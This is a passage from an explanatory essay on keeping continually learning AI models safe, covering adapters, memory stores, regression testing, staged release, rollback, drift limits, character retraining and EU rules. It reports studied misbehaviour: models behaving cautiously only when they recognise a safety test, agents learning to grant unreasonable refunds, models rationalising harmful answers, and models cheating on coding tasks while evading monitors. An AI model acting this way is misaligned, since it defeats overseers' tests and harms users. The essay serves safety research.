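Instead of changing the shared weights, a developer can train a small *adapter* for each user or organisation. A common type leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter made of B and A with a width of 8 needs only about 66,000. Kongsilp's model learned through an adapter of this width. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) proposes that personal agents review recent sessions, repair mistakes and train the results into their weights while their user is away.

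Separate adapters prevent one user's lesson from reaching everyone else, and deleting an adapter deletes everything it learned, but each adapter has little data to learn from. All of Kongsilp's lives that learned from the model's own judgment improved and then decayed, and adapters designed to protect old learning did not prevent this.

Separate adapters also give harmful users a model better trained to help them. A fraudster's adapter may train only on fraud, so it could lose its refusals much faster than a shared model would. The developer would have to filter and test each adapter, and delete a fraudster's adapter when banning them.

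The other option is to leave the weights unchanged and let the agent update only a persistent store of memories and skills. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) divides what an agent carries from task to task into these two parts. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends storing as much as possible in plain language, where people can read, correct or delete it. In one technique it describes, a second model is given a set of answers and their scores and is asked to write better standing instructions for the first, so the strategies the first model has learned are visible in its instructions.

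The essay acknowledges that readable memory does not yet perform as well as training the weights, and that one set of instructions may not hold everything useful. Agents can also learn bad lessons from readable memory, as when Shao's agents inferred from a stored rating that they should grant unreasonable refunds. Someone who reads that note can delete it, but a bad lesson can still spread if many users share the same memory, so readable memory needs the same separation between users as adapters do.

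### Why a test of one version expires

A safety test of a frozen model remains valid until the developer releases a new model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that test results for a model that learns during use have a "half-life". On a five-hour cycle like Composer's, a company can release 34 versions in a week, so by the end of a week-long outside evaluation, users no longer have the model that was tested.

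The Oxford analysis describes two hypothetical ways in which CodeBot could drift from the version that passed safety testing. It might learn to give in when users push back against a refusal, because many users who say they are security professionals really are. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of a safety test and become more cautious only during tests.

Developers can run a fixed set of *regression tests* on every version to check whether it has become worse. Cursor does this before each release. Developers need to compare each version with a fixed reference, because small losses add up. Suppose each update lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests by 0.1 percentage points, starting from 95 per cent. A test with 1,000 prompts has a typical error of about 0.7 points, too large to reliably detect the drop from a single update. After 100 updates, which would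 take about three weeks at one every five hours, the rate would have fallen to 85 per cent.

Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warns that models may adapt to tests that developers run continually, especially if the results influence training. The Oxford analysis makes the same point. A developer can keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, but good tests are expensive, and Chan points out that present methods already cost too much to run continually. In one scenario from the talk, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

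In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as well as what it is like at one moment. Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system through long simulated histories with different users, including hostile ones, and regularly pause the learning to measure each copy's abilities and tendencies. They could then train a monitor on these histories to forecast how a deployed system will change.

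Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two possible obstacles to the proposal, both taken from the mathematics of changing systems. Tiny differences in experience might grow until forecasts become useless, as they do with the weather. A system might also have several stable ways of behaving, some of which the simulations never reach. A problem could exist even if every simulated history is good, although a single bad one would be enough to prove it. How serious these obstacles are for real models is still an empirical question.

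Looking inside the model might give earlier warning than testing its behaviour. The Oxford analysis suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still present, though it says the tools for tracking them through learning do not yet exist. In OpenAI's experiments with bad advice, an internal warning sign appeared before any behavioural test failed, which is somewhat encouraging.

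### Staged release and rollback

In a *staged release*, a new version first serves a small share of users. This limits how many people a bad update reaches and works well for common, visible faults. Rare harms are harder to catch. Suppose a product handles a million conversations between updates, and a new version causes serious harm in one of every 100,000. A trial on 1 per cent of conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a single case. A longer trial would catch more but would also make the training data older.

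*Rollback* means restoring an earlier version of the model, which requires the developer to keep one that is known to be safe. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, the earlier version was also sycophantic. The developer also has to find the records that caused the problem, or the next update may reintroduce it. The Oxford analysis proposes mandatory logs of what a model learned in deployment, which would help developers find those records.

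*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) examines when a failure is repaired and when it is merely absent from the current tests. The models trained on insecure code show why this matters, since further training on good conversations only partly repaired them. Restoring a version from before the damage is safer than training the damage away, but it discards everything useful the model has learned since.

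### Limits on drift

A developer can also limit how far the model moves from the version that passed the tests. A common measure is

D = E[log (π_new(y|x) / π_tested(y|x))]

which averages, over the new model's answers, how much more probable each has become than it was in the tested version. The Oxford analysis suggests that exceeding a set limit should automatically trigger a new evaluation. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly suggest stopping the learning before forecasts become unreliable, and "circuit-breakers" that pause or reverse it when a monitor detects trouble.

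Drift has to be measured from the tested version, because if the developer limits only the distance from the previous version, 100 small steps can still add up to a large change. An average can also hide a large change in a few conversations. If the model changes completely for one user in 1,000, so that its typical answers to that user become 22,000 times more probable than before, and stays the same for everyone else, D is only about 0.01. A developer would therefore need to measure drift separately for different kinds of users and requests. It can be hard to know which kinds to check, as the case of the model that targeted vulnerable users shows.

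Any limit strict enough to guarantee safety would probably also prevent much of the learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers bounded, readable updates enough for most work, but suggests that some of the hardest problems, such as cancer research, might need updates without such limits.

### Repeating the character training

*Character training* teaches a model to follow a written description of its values, often called a constitution. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a continually learning model a small amount of this training before each day's redeployment, in a loop like the one Jackson and colleagues describe for Cursor's Composer. Their account doesn't mention character training.

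One experiment suggests that adding a small amount of safety data to further training can preserve a model's resistance to jailbreaks. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers further trained several models on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry material. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model. When they mixed in 3,000 examples from the original safety training, the rate stayed at about 2 per cent.

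Unlike the chemistry examples, the experiments in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) rewarded models for breaking rules. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind.

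| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | about the same as the character-trained model |
| Character-trained model | 60% | about the same as the original model |
| Character-trained model, constitution still rewarded on some other prompts | – | 65% |

Continuing to reward models for following their constitution slowed the change in their behavior but did not stop it. Reminding the trained models of their constitution did not restore their refusals. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted the change about as well, so the rule did not cause the slowdown.

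Character training also changed the reasoning that the models wrote before giving harmful answers. For the character-trained models, 92 per cent of harmful answers followed written reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 per cent for the original model. In a second experiment, the models could cheat on programming tasks. The character-trained models still learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's.

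These experiments suggest that repeated safety training can counteract forgetting but is much weaker against a reward that favours misconduct. This is consistent with Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbots, which stayed harmful even when safety examples made up most of the training data. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers deliberately and consistently, so training on a filtered pool of mostly honest users would push a model less strongly toward misconduct. But if the success score still counts refusals as failures, the developer needs to correct the score in addition to repeating the safety training.

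Repeated character training could also have side effects, because training one trait can change others. *Side Effects of Character Training* found that most character-trained models adopted the values their developers intended, but it also tested them on other constitutions to check for such changes.

### What existing rules require

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that learning after release could undermine rules that focus on the model as released, because a safe model could become unsafe through data poisoning or by losing its safety training. According to the Oxford analysis, the EU AI Act assumes a clear line between development and deployment.

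The EU AI Act has specific provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn, such as some systems used in hiring or education. Article 15 requires providers to address feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe a learning loop and its limits beforehand, but may struggle to predict what the system will learn.

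These provisions do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The provisions will not cover most coding assistants or general chatbots.

In 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies that sign it commit to updating their safety reports when further training materially changes a model's capabilities. They must generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months if the model has changed. A product updated every five hours could go through nearly 900 versions in that time.

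Company safety frameworks have also addressed updates. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of fine-tuning improvements. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for one after a sixfold increase in effective computing power or three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered incremental updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. All three companies have since revised their frameworks. The assessments were mainly meant to detect dangerous new abilities, so they could have missed an update that made a model refuse less often without making it more capable.
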